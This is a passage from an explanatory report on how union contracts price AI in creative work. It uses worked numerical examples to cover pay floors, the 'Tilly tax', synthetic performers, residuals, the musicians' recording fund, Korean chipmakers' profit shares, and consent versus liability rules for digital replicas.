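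The fee can protect wages even if nobody pays it. A fee of 40 cuts the value of the firm's AI fallback from 100 to 60 per job, which raises pay from 50 to 70. A fee of 100 makes the fallback worth nothing, and pay returns to 100.

### The writers' rule of 2023

The Writers Guild of America won an indirect floor of this kind in its 2023 contract. Studios pay less for a rewrite than for a new screenplay, so a studio could otherwise generate a draft with AI and hire a writer to revise it at the lower rate. The contract prevents this by not counting AI-generated text as source material or literary material. A writer who reworks an AI screenplay must get at least the minimum for writing a screenplay, and the AI draft cannot reduce the writer's credit or the later payments that depend on that credit.

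If a full script costs 100, a rewrite costs 40 and the AI draft costs 5, the studio pays 45 without the rule and 105 with it. The rule works like a fee of 60 on the AI draft, paid to the writer who does the rewrite. The studio can still gain from a draft that saves time or improves the script, but it can no longer use one to pay the writer less.

### What advertisers pay for a replica or a synthetic performer

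The actors' union set explicit prices for AI in its 2025 Commercials Contracts, negotiated with the Joint Policy Committee, which bargains for advertisers and their agencies. Performers in commercials earn a session fee for the work itself, use fees when the advertisement runs, and holding fees that keep them exclusive to the advertiser. They can earn far more from use fees than from the session fee.

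The memorandum of agreement published by SAG-AFTRA (2025) sets the price of a digital replica at 1.5 times the minimum session fee for each commercial in which it replaces an in-person performance by the actor. The advertiser also owes use and holding fees as if the actor had been there. All of this goes to the actor, and the advertiser pays benefit contributions on top. The 1.5 multiplier applies only to the session fee, and the advertiser can credit one session fee against use fees, as it can for work in person. So a replica costs half a session fee more than the actor would, before counting what the advertiser saves on the shoot.

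A synthetic performer, an AI-made character that looks like a real person but is not an identifiable one, costs less than a human performer if the advertisement runs for a long time. When a synthetic performer appears beside at least one human principal performer, the memorandum requires 1.5 session fees and benefit contributions "based upon" those fees and the use and holding fees a human would have earned. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the advertiser owes the use fees themselves. *2025 SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contracts MOAs Transform in the Digital Age* (Marcus, Isselin and Faro, 2025), a summary by the employers' lawyers, repeats the wording unchanged.

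According to the Joint Policy Committee's *Joint Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) Regarding the 2025 SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contracts* (2025), the advertiser pays 1.5 session fees and the contributions on them. It also pays the contributions that would have been due on use and holding fees, but not those fees themselves. All of the money goes to the union's health and retirement plans, not to performers.

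The difference is large. The table below uses an illustrative session fee of $1,000 and leaves out holding fees, the cost of the AI and the cost of the shoot. The use fees and the 23.5 percent benefit rate come from SAG-AFTRA's summary of the contract.

| Principal role in a streaming commercial | Four weeks of use ($1,300) | One year of use ($10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Actor in person | $1,610 | $12,350 |
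| Digital replica of an actor | $2,220 | $12,970 |
| Synthetic performer beside a human | $2,160 | $4,200 |

The synthetic performer costs more than the actor for a four-week run but about a third as much for a full year. It becomes cheaper once use fees exceed about 1.85 times the session fee, whatever that fee is. Extras earn no use fees, so a synthetic extra costs 1.5 times as much as a human one, except in crowd scenes. There, once the advertiser has paid 45 human extras, additional synthetic ones are free.

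SAG-AFTRA said it had "removed economic advantages for the use of synthetic performers" when it asked members to approve the contract. The charge alone removes those advantages for extras and short runs. For longer runs, the claim depends on another clause, which forbids using a synthetic performer "primarily or materially for reasons of economy". An advertiser that breaks this rule must pay the benefit plans what a human would have earned, including use and holding fees. This penalty only raises the cost to about that of a human, so an advertiser that expects to avoid it some of the time may still save money. The union would also have to show that saving money was a main reason, and most advertisers could name a creative one.

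The price is least certain when an advertisement has no human principal performer. The two sides must then negotiate in good faith over "the amount of the contribution, if any". The clause sets no minimum and no default amount if the talks fail. An advertiser that replaces two of three actors owes two known charges plus the remaining actor's pay, but one that replaces all three might owe more, less or nothing. The Joint Policy Committee tells such advertisers to be ready to explain why they are hiring no human principals, which gives the union a chance to object.

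If an advertiser makes a synthetic performer by prompting an AI system with a particular actor's name or image, it needs that actor's consent and must pay the actor at least one session fee. It owes nothing more under the AI section, so this can cost less than the standard charge if the actor accepts the minimum.

There appear to be no public figures on how often advertisers have paid for synthetic performers. The benefit plans must report the role, commercial and amount for each use to the union, so the union should be able to count the payments. Even a published count would be hard to interpret, because a low number could mean that the charge deters advertisers, that they had little interest in synthetic performers anyway, or that they were not reporting them.

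### The "Tilly tax" in film and television

In 2026 the union sought a similar rule from the film and television studios. People in the industry called it the "Tilly tax", after Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress whose debut had angered many actors. *Actors union is bargaining for 'Tilly tax' on AI film characters* (Swezey, 2026) described it during the talks as a fee that would make a synthetic performer cost as much as a real actor. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, said, "We've got to make sure the economic incentives drive work for humans."

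The version that the industry expected would have made AI cost more than a union performer. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, a producer would have paid into a compensation fund whatever it would have paid a union member for the role. In the example, that fee is 100, which brings the cost of AI to 160. A fee of 40 would have made the costs equal, but the union would have needed to know the producer's AI costs to set it. Human pay is easier to look up because the contract already lists the minimum rates.

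Two studio sources told TheWrap that the idea was a nonstarter because the studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. The studios have long been reluctant to write terms for technology that nobody has yet used in production, and that reluctance contributed to the impasse over AI that led to the 2023 strike. Their position has some merit because a fee fixed for four years could turn out far too high or too low. But waiting is also risky for them, because a producer who bargains over a synthetic performer after booking the sets is exposed to hold-up.

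The final contract contains no fixed fee. The producer must notify the union, bargain with it and show that the synthetic performer adds enough value to the film to justify its use. If the two sides disagree, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages that may exceed what a human would have earned. Crabtree-Ireland expects the process to take about a month, and he regards the uncertainty as "itself a deterrent".

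How strongly arbitration deters AI use compared with a fixed fee depends on what producers expect from an arbitrator. Suppose a producer sees an even chance of having to pay 150. The expected cost is 75, so AI needs to add 35 in value to be worth using, compared with 60 under the fixed fee. At those odds, arbitration matches the fixed fee only if the possible award reaches 200, or if the delay and risk weigh heavily on the producer. Unlike a tax, arbitration also brings in no money when the union agrees that the use is justified, unless the two sides negotiate a payment.

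The studios did accept a minimum fee for replicas they do not make themselves, such as one an actor already owns. Until 2026, a producer needed the actor's consent and owed benefit contributions, but the two could agree on any fee. The new contract sets the minimum at the day performer rate, as the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) explains, so the minimum rises with actors' pay. The contract also adds residuals where a human performance would have earned them.

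This floor may be low for longer roles. If a replica replaces ten days of an actor's work and the producer owes one day's pay, the fee is a tenth of what the actor would have cost. In the example, the producer would pay 70 for AI instead of 100 for a person, and so still save 30. Actors can refuse to consent for so little, so the floor matters most to those who have no other offers and would otherwise have accepted even less.

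### What a floor on AI use blocks

A floor on AI use stops some uses that would leave the firm and its workers better off overall. If AI costs 60 and replaces a person paid 100 who could earn 40 elsewhere, the two sides together gain when AI adds more than 20 in value over the person's work. With a fee of 60, which equals the worker's loss from moving, the firm would use AI only in those cases. A fee of 100 also blocks uses that add between 20 and 60, and a fee of 150 blocks everything up to 110. If the person could earn 100 elsewhere, they would need no compensation, and any fee above 40 would stop the firm from switching to AI that did the work equally well, even though the switch would save 40 and hurt no one.

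The waste is greatest when no person would have had the job. Suppose an advertisement is worth 90 to a small business. An actor at 100 is too expensive, but AI at 60 leaves a gain of 30. If the business must also pay a fee of 100 to use AI, it makes no advertisement, no actor gets work and the benefit plans receive nothing. With a fee of 20, the business would gain 10 and the plans would receive 20.

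Under the commercials contract, an advertiser that uses AI to translate an actor's lines into another language in the actor's own voice owes 1.5 session fees plus use and holding fees for each translated commercial, according to the Joint Policy Committee. That is a high price for a version the advertiser might not have made without AI, though it may also protect the actor who would otherwise have recorded the translation.

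Defenders of a floor can reply that it still allows the uses where AI adds the most value. A fee equal to human pay removes the firm's reason to use AI just because it is cheaper, but if a scene is worth 250 with AI and 160 with a person, the producer will pay the fee to gain the extra 90. Crabtree-Ireland gave TheWrap examples of what producers say they want synthetic performers for, such as stunts that are too dangerous or physically impossible for a human. The strength of this reply depends on the size of the fee, because at 1.5 times human pay the scene in this example would not be worth making with AI.

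A displaced performer may lose health coverage as well as pay, because coverage under union plans depends on earnings. This supports setting the fee above 60 in the example and sending some of the money to the plans. But the performer who lost the role gets nothing directly from a payment to the plans, whereas an actor whose replica does the work receives the full fee and can still take another job.

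The contracts also limit the waste through exemptions. An advertiser can change the color of an actor's shirt or add an echo to the voice without paying, and it owes no extra fee for a replica if the actor could have done the same work during a session already paid for. These exemptions lower the price where AI takes little or no work from anyone, but each one has to be defined, and producers have a reason to interpret the definition too broadly.

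## Residuals, royalties and profit shares

A firm can pay workers out of the saving from AI through a fee for each job that AI does, a lump sum, a share of revenue or a share of profit. These four methods can lead the firm to make different decisions about AI even when they cost it the same on average.

### A lump sum or a fee per job

In the running example, AI saves the firm 400 on ten jobs after the set-up cost. Suppose the union lets the firm use AI in return for 300 of that. The firm could pay the 300 as a lump sum or pay 30 for each of the ten jobs. Either way, it keeps 100 and adopts AI.

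Now suppose there is an eleventh job, which a person does for 100 and AI could do for 80, including the cost of having someone check its work. If the firm has paid a lump sum, it owes nothing more for using AI, so it gives the job to AI and saves 20. If it instead owes a fee of 30 for each job AI does, AI would cost 110, so the person keeps the job. As with any fee on AI use, whether this leaves the two sides worse off in total depends on what the person could earn elsewhere.

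A lump sum can also stop a firm from adopting AI. If an industry-wide contract charged every adopting firm 300, a firm with eight jobs would not adopt, because AI would save it only 260 after set-up costs. A fee of 30 per job would cost that firm 240, so it would adopt and keep 20. At a firm with twenty jobs, workers would get 300 from the lump sum and 600 from the fee.

Kamien and Tauman (1986), in *Fees Versus Royalties and the Private Value of a Patent*, compared the same two forms of payment for patents. In their model, an inventor licenses a cost-cutting technology to competing firms but doesn't make the product. The inventor earns more from a fixed fee than from a royalty on each unit, and consumers are also better off. A royalty adds to the cost of every unit, so firms produce less than they would under a fixed fee. Firms are willing to pay a large fixed fee because a firm without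 a license would face rivals with lower costs.

A union that can withhold its consent to AI is in a position like that of an inventor licensing a patent, which suggests that it should ask for a lump sum. But its members also sell the labor that AI replaces. Wang (1998), in *Fee versus Royalty Licensing in a Cournot Duopoly*, found that a patent owner who competes with the firm it licenses does better with a royalty, which keeps the rival's costs up. A fee for each job AI replaces helps workers in the same way, by making some jobs too expensive to automate. A union therefore has reason to prefer the lump sum if it cares mostly about money and the fee if it cares mostly about jobs.

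### Who pays for a flop

Suppose the ten jobs go into making a film that has an equal chance of earning 800 or 2,400. It earns 1,600 on average, and AI costs 600 in either case, so the average profit is 1,000. Workers would receive 300 on average from either an 18.75 percent share of revenue or a 30 percent share of profit.

| Form of payment | Workers, flop | Firm, flop | Workers, hit | Firm, hit |
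|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lump sum of 300 | 300 | −100 | 300 | 1,500 |
| Fee of 30 per job | 300 | −100 | 300 | 1,500 |
| 18.75% of revenue | 150 | 50 | 450 | 1,350 |
| 30% of profit | 60 | 140 | 540 | 1,260 |

With a lump sum or a fee per job, the firm bears all the risk. A profit share puts the most risk on workers, who get nine times as much from a hit as from a flop. Shareholders can spread their money over many companies, but most people have one job at a time, so workers would usually accept less than 300 for certain in place of a share that averages 300. A small producer might still prefer to offer a share, because owing 300 after a flop could bankrupt it.

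Workers with a profit share don't normally have to cover losses. If the film earned only 500, the firm would lose 100 and the workers would get nothing, but they would not owe 30.

A revenue share can also stop the firm from spending money that would pay off. Suppose an extra scene costs 100 and adds 115 to revenue. The firm would keep only about 93 of the 115, so it would leave the scene out. If workers instead received 30 percent of profit, the firm would keep 70 percent of the extra 15 and film the scene. But as with any share of a net saving, the workers have to trust the firm's cost figures.

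### Streaming residuals for writers

Streaming services sell subscriptions, so an episode has no revenue of its own to share. Hollywood writers therefore receive fixed residuals that depend on the service and the episode's length. The table shows what writers receive under the 2026 WGA contract for a one-hour episode on Netflix, Amazon or Disney+. The bonus amounts come from the Writers Guild of America East's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ*.

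| When the writer wrote the episode | Residuals over three years | Bonus for a hit |
|---|---|---|
| Under the 2023 contract | $87,546 | $16,415, or $24,622 if released after January 1, 2027 |
| Year 1 of the 2026 contract | $89,370 | $25,135 |
| Years 2 and 3 | $91,605 | $25,764 |
| Year 4 | $93,895 | $26,408 |

The increase in the first year comes from a 6 percent rise in the foreign part of the residual, which only the largest services pay. The later increases are 2.5 percent each on the whole amount. Together the increases come to about 7 percent, while most minimum payments for writing rise by 11 percent, so residuals will make up a slightly smaller part of these writers' income. The same hour of television earns much less on a smaller service such as Peacock, where an episode written in the second year brings $37,390.

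The writer gets these amounts whether or not the episode is popular. Only the bonus depends on success, and it is due when a program's viewership measure reaches 20 percent of the service's domestic subscribers. For programs released after January 1, 2027, the contract raises the bonus from 50 to 75 percent of the residual for the first year. An episode from the second year of the contract would earn its writer $117,369 if it is a hit and $91,605 if it is not, a difference of 28 percent. Under the revenue share in the film example, a hit pays workers three times as much as a flop. A program that reaches 19 percent earns no bonus, and one that reaches 60 percent earns the same bonus as one that reaches 20 percent.

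When a studio licensed a program to free television abroad, the writer had been due a fixed residual of up to 35 percent of a standard minimum rate. The studios proposed to pay only 1.2 percent of revenue on new licenses instead, which would have moved more risk to writers. The two sides compromised on dramas made for the big-budget streaming market, and the fixed amount for those now rises or falls with foreign revenue. The benchmark for a half-hour program is $281,962.50 in foreign revenue, so a program that earned half of that would bring the writer half of the fixed residual.

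To enforce payments that depend on revenue, the guild has to check that revenue. The contract requires the major studios to report foreign and domestic revenue separately, along with their revenue from subscriptions, rentals and pay television. It also funds residuals audits that the guild runs jointly with other Hollywood unions. A fixed residual is easier to enforce because the guild only needs to know that the program is on the service.

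A studio can also turn residuals back into something like a lump sum by paying them in advance as part of an actor's salary. The actors' 2026 contract limits this practice. According to the Association of Talent Agents, producers may no longer prepay the streaming success bonus under contracts signed from July 2026. For actors who earn less than $80,000 per week or episode, up from $75,000 under the old rule, advance payments of other residuals cannot exceed 15 percent of salary. The same cap will cover the first $80,000 of higher salaries. Without such limits, an actor with few offers might give up a possible bonus for very little.

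### When only human work earns a residual

A residual makes human work more expensive. If a person costs 100 now and the firm expects to pay another 20 in residuals, AI at 60 saves 60 per job instead of 40. The firm with only four jobs, which had no reason to buy AI before, would now switch, because AI would cost it 420 and people would cost it 480. The incentive to switch is strongest for works that the firm expects to keep earning money the longest, since it expects to pay the largest residuals on those.

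The saving returns to 40 if AI-made work carries the same residual. Deciding who should receive the money is easiest when the AI imitates a particular person. Under the actors' 2026 contract, if a producer uses a replica of an actor that someone else made, the actor now receives residuals for any performance that would have earned a human actor residuals.

The new rule supplements the minimum fee described in "Pay floors for people and pay floors for AI". In that example, a producer paid 70 to use a replica for a role that would have cost 100 with an actor. If the actor's work also carried an expected residual of 20 and the replica's did not, the replica would save the producer 50. If both carried the residual, the replica would save 30.

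The contract sets no comparable residual for a synthetic performer, since there is no actor to owe it to, though the union can ask for one when it bargains over a particular film. The asymmetry therefore remains where AI replaces an actor completely. In the example, using the synthetic performer saves the producer 60 before any payment the union negotiates.

### The musicians' recording fund

In the 1940s, the American musicians' union directed such payments to different recipients, using a fee on records to hire people to play live. Records had let radio stations and jukebox owners provide music without employing a band, so the musicians who made them were helping to replace other musicians.

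The American Federation of Musicians, led by James Petrillo, told the recording companies in June 1942 that its members would stop making records on August 1. *The Musicians and Petrillo* (Leiter 1953) explains why the ban took so long to work. The companies had built up stocks of recordings, and a wartime shortage of shellac, the resin in the discs, had already limited how many records they could press. They also recorded singers with vocal backgrounds instead of a band until Petrillo warned the leading singers to stop. The British musicians' union supported the ban by blocking exports of records to the United States. In a Gallup poll at the end of that summer, 73 percent of respondents wanted the government to take legal action to stop Petrillo.

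In February 1943 the union proposed that companies pay a fee for each record into a fund to reduce unemployment among musicians. The companies refused to pay for the benefit of people they had never employed. They also objected to letting the union alone decide how to spend the fund, according to *the silence was deafening*, a history by the union's New York branch, Local 802 AFM.

Competition between the companies ended the dispute. Decca signed in September 1943 and recorded almost all the new songs while Columbia and RCA Victor held out. In June 1944 the National War Labor Board, which settled wartime labor disputes, ordered the musicians back to work and told the two sides to negotiate over a fund. The union refused to return without the terms Decca had accepted, even when President Roosevelt asked it to in October. By then the government had relaxed the limits on shellac, and Columbia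 and RCA Victor risked losing their artists to Decca. They signed in November 1944, more than 27 months after the ban began.

The fee ran from a quarter of a cent on a 35-cent record to five cents on a two-dollar record, and was 2.5 percent of the price for more expensive records. It averaged about 1 percent of the retail price, according to *Shapiro v. Rosenbaum* (Gignoux 1959), a federal judge's ruling in a later lawsuit over the fund. About 600 companies eventually agreed to pay. Record prices did not rise and output kept growing, so there is no sign that the fee slowed recording.

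The fee was also badly matched to the harm. It was the same for a record that someone played at home and one that a radio station played every day in place of a band. Households bought about 80 percent of records, jukebox operators 19 percent and radio stations 1 percent. The union had wanted to stop stations from using records at all, but gave up that aim when it settled for the fund.

The first fund collected about $4.5 million, and the union spent almost all of it between 1947 and 1950 on nearly 19,000 free performances at schools, veterans' hospitals and other institutions. In the first round, each local branch got $10.43 per member, but the three largest got $2 for each member beyond their first 5,000. At the time, a musician earned $41.25 for a three-hour recording session. Some members complained that branches hired their favorites, who were not always unemployed, though Leiter attributes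 many of the complaints to disgruntled members.

In 1947 Congress passed the Taft-Hartley Act, which barred most payments from employers to unions, and the record companies stopped paying into the fund at the end of the year. The musicians responded with a second recording ban, which lasted about 11 months and ended when both sides agreed to an independent trustee, whom the companies chose. Shareholders sued to stop the payments, but Judge Gignoux ruled that they were legal because the trustee did not represent the employees. Over ten years, the companies paid in more than $23 million. The trustee paid nearly $16 million of that to musicians in over 1.35 million payments, averaging just under $12.

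The American Federation of Musicians describes the fund as the largest single employer of live musicians in the world when payments began in 1947, but it replaced only a small part of the work that musicians had lost. Radio stations alone paid their 2,450 staff musicians $10.75 million in 1949, more than twice what the first fund ever spent. In *Stage to Studio*, the historian James Kraft calls the fund the first that a union had forced employers to finance for workers displaced by technology, according to *A New Sound of Music*, a review in H-Soz-Kult. But Kraft says that it made up for musicians' losses only "partially", and that technological change had a "devastating" effect on working musicians as a group. About a quarter of professional instrumentalists worked in movie theaters in 1928, before sound films eliminated most of those jobs.

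The fund also divided musicians over who should get the money. In 1955 Petrillo negotiated higher payments into the union's funds but no increase in the basic rate for recording. Some full-time recording musicians objected that their work was financing concerts by others, and after a strike in 1958 a group in Los Angeles formed a rival union. A residual paid to the person who did the work avoids this conflict but gives nothing to the people the recording replaced. Unions in coal and on the docks later used royalties to pay for members' benefits (see "Contracts that sold the right to automate").

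### Profit shares at SK hynix and Samsung

The largest recent profit shares come from South Korea's two big memory chip makers, SK hynix and Samsung Electronics, whose profits have soared because AI data centers need their chips. Their workers are therefore sharing gains from selling AI chips rather than from using AI to do the workers' jobs. The deals are evidence of how a profit share works under pressure, but they don't show that workers can capture the savings from automation.

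SK hynix had set aside 10 percent of its operating profit for bonuses since 2021, but it capped each person's bonus at 1,000 percent of monthly base salary, or half a year's pay. Once bonuses reached the cap, higher profits no longer raised them. In September 2025 the company agreed to remove the cap, and 95.4 percent of the voting union delegates approved the agreement, according to Asia Business Daily's *Union Delegates Approve Agreement on the 4th, Signing Ceremony on the 5th*. The new terms were to last ten years, with 80 percent of each bonus due at once and the rest over the next two years, according to Asia Business Daily's *10% of Operating Profit Allocated to Performance Bonuses*.

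About 33,000 employees then became eligible for bonuses of around 700 million won ($512,000) each, and the company went back to the unions for new terms. *SK hynix unions agree to receive half of bonuses in cash* (Nam, 2026) reports that production workers rejected a plan to pay 60 percent of the bonus in shares, then accepted one that pays half in shares, with 57 percent in favor. The company may also defer up to 3 percent of wages in a year when it makes a loss, so workers now carry a little of the risk of bad years. Unlike the hold-up examples, in which workers reopen the deal after the firm has invested, this case involved a company reopening a ten-year promise after one year because it had become so expensive. Some employees formed a new union in protest, and individual shareholders sued the chief executive, arguing that bonuses linked to operating profit need shareholders' approval.

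The deal also changed what workers at Samsung expected. Membership of one Samsung union grew from about 6,300 in September 2025 to more than 76,000 in April 2026 after staff saw the bonuses at SK hynix, according to JURIST's *Samsung Electronics reaches last-minute wage deal with labor union* (2026). A threatened strike put chip supplies at risk until the government mediated a settlement in May. The settlement made around 78,000 employees eligible for about $370,000 each in 2026 and set up a ten-year bonus system for chip workers, according to Sobhan's *Samsung avoids strike as workers approve massive bonus deal* (2026). The special bonus is paid entirely in Samsung stock, according to Financial News (2026), so its value to workers also depends on the share price.

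Samsung's other divisions earned far less. The South China Morning Post's *US$402,000 bonus splits Samsung device and chip workers as anger, feud mount* (2026) reported a 100-fold gap in compensation between chip workers and those who make phones and other devices. A smaller union that represents consumer electronics workers asked a court to block the deal. Samsung's largest union reportedly lost its majority status when many members left after the talks (Fan, 2026, *Samsung's biggest union loses majority status after bonus talks*).

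A share of the whole company's profit barely affects whether the firm uses AI, because the firm keeps the same percentage of any saving. In the running example, profit is 600 with people and 1,000 with AI, so a pool of 10 percent would grow from 60 to 100. But if the pool goes only to current employees, the ten people replaced by AI would get nothing, and the colleagues who stayed would gain from their departure. By July 2026, Korean unions' demands for large profit-linked bonuses and job protection against AI had spread to carmakers and heavy industry, according to The Straits Times' *Samsung's $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (2026).

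In September the labor ministry issued new guidelines under which a bonus set as a fixed percentage of profit cannot be a mandatory subject of collective bargaining, according to The Korea Times' *Labor ministry's new guidelines exclude profit-linked bonus demands from mandatory bargaining* (2026). A company can still agree to such a bonus, but the guidelines allow it to refuse to negotiate over one.

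## Bans, consent and notice: rules on when AI may be used

Floors and residuals make AI more expensive, but a firm that pays them can use as much AI as it likes. A use restriction limits the firm's decision to use AI. The table lists the main kinds of restriction roughly from strongest to weakest, based on how much say they give the people whose work is at stake.

| Rule | What the firm must do | If workers object |
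|---|---|---|
| Ban | Keep AI out of the work | AI stays out unless the union agrees to change the contract |
| Individual consent | Ask the person concerned | The firm cannot use that person's work or likeness, but may hire someone else |
| Union consent | Ask the union | The firm cannot use AI |
| Notice and bargaining | Tell the union in advance and negotiate | The firm can go ahead once the talks have run their course |
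| Human review | Have a person check what the AI produces | The firm can go ahead |
| Minimum staffing | Keep a set number of people | The firm can use AI for the rest |

In the running example, pay fell from 100 to 50 because the firm could fall back on AI at a full cost of 60 per job. A ban or a union's refusal removes that fallback, and pay returns to 100. Notice only delays the fallback. Suppose the contract runs for two years and the firm must give two months' notice, during which it still pays people at the old rate. Falling back on AI then costs about 66 per job instead of 60, and pay rises from 50 to about 53. Notice is worth much more on a short project, and if the whole project lasts two months, it amounts to a ban.

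Human review adds to the cost of AI. If a person doing the full job costs 100 and checking the AI's work takes a quarter of that person's time, AI with review costs 85 and saves 15. The saving disappears once checking takes 40 percent of the person's time. Once the firm has paid for the set-up, it would not go back to using people until checking took 70 percent. The review rule also becomes less costly on its own as AI makes fewer mistakes and the checks get quicker.

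A staffing rule can be stricter than its place in the table suggests. If the firm must keep people in six of the ten jobs, AI can do only four, which is too few to repay the set-up cost, so the firm doesn't buy it. If the rule protects five jobs, AI does the other five for 450 instead of 500, and the firm buys it.

### A right to refuse and a right to be paid

The legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed drew the distinction that matters most here in their 1972 article *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*. Under a property rule, anyone who wants what another person owns must pay a price the owner agrees to. Under a liability rule, they can take it without the owner's consent if they pay an amount that a court or other outsider sets. Inalienability forbids the transfer even when both sides want it.

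Consent rules are property rules, and a fee on AI use is a liability rule. A ban in a union contract is also a property rule, not an inalienability rule, because the union can sell the firm an exception. The 2026 actors' contract contains something close to an inalienable right. The Association of Talent Agents' summary lists a rule against producers using a minor's digital replica to depict the child nude or in simulated sex, and the rule applies even with consent.

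Suppose an actor has the right to refuse the use of a replica. The actor would earn 100 for a role, and the producer could use the replica for 30 instead, so the producer would pay up to 70 for consent. If the actor could earn 40 elsewhere in the freed time, the actor loses 60 by agreeing. Any price between 60 and 70 leaves both better off, and with equal bargaining power they settle on 65. If the actor could earn only 20 elsewhere, the loss is 80, which is more than the producer would pay, so the replica isn't used. The producer therefore buys consent when the actor could earn more in the freed time than the replica costs, and otherwise doesn't use the replica.

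An actor with only a right to be paid cannot stop the producer from using the replica. Suppose an arbitrator sets the payment at 50. The producer uses the replica in both cases and gains 20 in each. The actor who could earn 20 elsewhere ends up with 70 instead of 100, so that actor loses 30 while the producer gains 20. If the arbitrator sets the payment at 80, the producer uses the replica in neither case, even though both sides could have gained in one of them. If the arbitrator knew each actor's loss exactly and set the payment equal to it, the replica would be used in the same cases as under a right to refuse. The actor whose replica is used would then be paid 60 instead of 65, and the producer would keep the whole gain.

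A right to refuse can also block a sale that would benefit both sides, as when an actor overestimates what the replica saves and asks for 120. An actor may also not want to appear in a certain film at any price. An individual's consent can permit a use that does more harm than good, because a star who sells a replica doesn't count the loss to the stand-in or the make-up artist.

### One person's consent or the union's

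Calabresi and Melamed argued that property rules can work badly when one buyer needs many owners to agree, as when a town wants a thousand plots of land for a park, because each owner can hold out for most of the gain. Suppose a producer would save 400 by using replicas of ten background actors in a scene, but only if all ten consent, and each would lose 20. The actors would lose 200 in total, so a deal is possible. But if each holds out for 50, the producer would have to pay 500 and drops the plan.

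In casting, the more common problem is that performers have little bargaining power, because a producer who has not hired anyone yet doesn't need any particular person's consent. SAG-AFTRA told members in *A.I. Consent* (2024) that a producer may refuse to hire a performer who won't agree to a replica. If nine actors want 60 each for their consent and a tenth would take 10, the producer hires the tenth. Individual consent is therefore worth little to an extra, though it is worth a lot to a star the film cannot do without.

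The 2026 contract adds a small check by requiring producers to have a reason they can state when they ask to scan a performer, although they don't have to volunteer it. The minimum fee for replicas that a producer did not make does more for performers with little bargaining power, because it limits how far one actor can undercut another.

Giving the union the right to consent solves both problems, since the union can set one price and nobody can undercut it. But a majority then decides for everyone, and it may block a replica that an actor wants to sell, or sell a right that some members would have kept. The actors' union has left consent to replicas mostly with individual actors and uses collective bargaining to set the terms around it.

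### "Significant additional value"

When a producer uses a synthetic performer, there is no individual to ask for consent. The 2026 actors' contract calls such a character a "Synthetic" and defines the term narrowly. The character must be made with generative AI, look like a real performer but not an identifiable one, fill a role for which the producer has hired no one, and have no human voice. An AI-made character voiced by an actor therefore seems to fall outside the clause.

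Producers declare that they do not intend to use a Synthetic in a human role that a person would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. They also commit to giving notice and bargaining on a strict schedule. The threat of arbitration with open-ended damages creates what Calabresi and Melamed call a liability rule, under which the union has no right to refuse but has a right to be paid an amount nobody knows in advance.

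The studios had reasons to prefer this clause to a ban or to the "Tilly tax" described in "Pay floors for people and pay floors for AI". It sets no fixed price and lets them make their case film by film. Ivy Kagen Bierman, an entertainment lawyer at Loeb & Loeb, told TheWrap that it lets the two sides discuss real projects as the technology develops and write something more concrete into the next contract if necessary. The studios also wanted a long period without strikes, which RedShark News' *No more strikes?* (2026) describes as their top priority in all their 2026 union talks.

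Some actors wanted a ban on AI and would see anything less as a failure by their union, according to an IndieWire article quoted in FeedBagel's *SAG-AFTRA's AI Deal Closes Key Loopholes in Hollywood Actor Protections*. TheWrap considers an outright ban impossible for any union to win while studios are experimenting more with AI. Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, conceded in France 24's *Hollywood studios and actors' union find common ground on AI* (2026) that the clause is not quite "a complete prohibition" but called it a very strong disincentive.

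The main objection is that the contract never defines "significant additional value". A producer could argue that the money saved on one role paid for a better battle scene, and the wording does not clearly exclude that. Critics inside the union told reporters that the term is too vague to enforce and that studios will test its limits. The union cannot strike over AI until 2030.

Producers have less room to use a Synthetic because they must show that it adds significant value over a digital replica of a real actor, as well as over a person on set. Crabtree-Ireland says there is "very little distinction" in capability between a Synthetic and a replica. If so, a stunt that is too dangerous for a person does not justify a Synthetic, because a replica could do it too, and the main advantage of a Synthetic is that the producer needs no actor's consent and pays no actor. His example of a case that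 might pass is a character who is artificial in the story. However, the test counts a replica as human performance, so a producer can satisfy it without bringing anyone to the set.

### Delay and uncertainty as a price

The clause's effect on a producer depends on the cost of waiting, the chance of losing in arbitration and the size of the award. Suppose, as before, that AI costs 60, an actor costs 100 and an arbitrator who rules for the union awards 150. Suppose also that the month of talks costs the producer another 20.

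| Kind of use | Chance of losing | Expected award | Expected total cost | Extra value needed to beat an actor at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly saves money | 90% | 135 | 215 | 115 |
| Adds a lot to the film | 10% | 15 | 95 | None |
| Either, if rulings are a coin toss | 50% | 75 | 155 | 55 |

If arbitrators can tell the two kinds of use apart, the clause works better than a fixed fee, which charges both the same. If they can't, the clause acts as a flat charge of 95, close to the fee of 100 that the industry had expected. If producers believe that arbitrators will nearly always side with them, the clause prevents very little use. At these figures, the synthetic performer costs less than an actor whenever the producer's chance of losing in arbitration is below about 13 percent, or below about 7 percent if the award is 300.

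A producer who dislikes risk will avoid using AI even at lower odds than these. The uncertainty will shrink as arbitrators decide cases, because later producers can see what earlier ones paid.

The cost of delay depends mostly on when the producer asks. A month of talks costs almost nothing while the script is still in development. If the sets and crew are already waiting at a cost of 5 a day, thirty days of talks cost 150, more than the actor would have been paid. Producers can avoid most of this cost by planning early, so the clause costs them most when they change their plans late.

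Delay also differs from a fee because nobody receives the money a producer loses by waiting, whereas a fee goes to the workers or their benefit plans. The union can recover some of that money by offering quick approval in return for a payment. If the delay would cost the producer 20, it would pay up to 20 to avoid it.

### Dubbing, strikes and transfers

The actors' contract recognizes two kinds of digital replica of a principal performer. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024) defines an employment-based replica as one made in connection with the performer's job on a film or show. An independently created replica is one the producer made without that connection. The 2026 changes mostly tighten the rules for employment-based replicas, and several of them close gaps that producers could have used to avoid asking for consent.

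Dubbing is the clearest case of a new right to refuse. Under the 2023 contract, a producer could use a replica to put an actor's performance into another language without consent. The new contract requires consent for films that start shooting on or after July 1, 2027, so an actor will be able to charge a studio that wants a Spanish dub in the actor's own voice. The rule may also help voice actors who record dubs, but only if the original actor refuses or asks for too much.

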